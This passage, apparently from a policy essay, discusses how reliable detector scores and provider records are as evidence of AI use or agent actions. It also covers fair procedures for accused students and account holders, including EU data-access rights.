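An independent check would help, but it often isn't possible. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one of those. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* argues that courts are better equipped than most institutions to handle this kind of evidence, because lawyers can call experts to challenge it. A professor who hears that an essay has a 68% chance of containing AI text may simply conclude that the student cheated.

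An accusation based on an account may name the wrong person even if the provider identified the account correctly. The account holder could look for logins from unfamiliar places, or show that other people knew the password. If the evidence is an agent's identifier, the agent's owner could ask the provider whether it logged the agent taking that action. A missing entry would support the owner's case, but it wouldn't be conclusive if the provider had deleted older records.

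In the EU, people have a right to ask a provider for the personal data it holds about them, which may include their conversations. A student accused of having a chatbot write an essay could use this history to show that the chatbot had only corrected the grammar. But the history might also contain questions about the student's health or family, so the student should be able to submit only the relevant conversation. The university should have to show the student its evidence and hear the reply before imposing a penalty.
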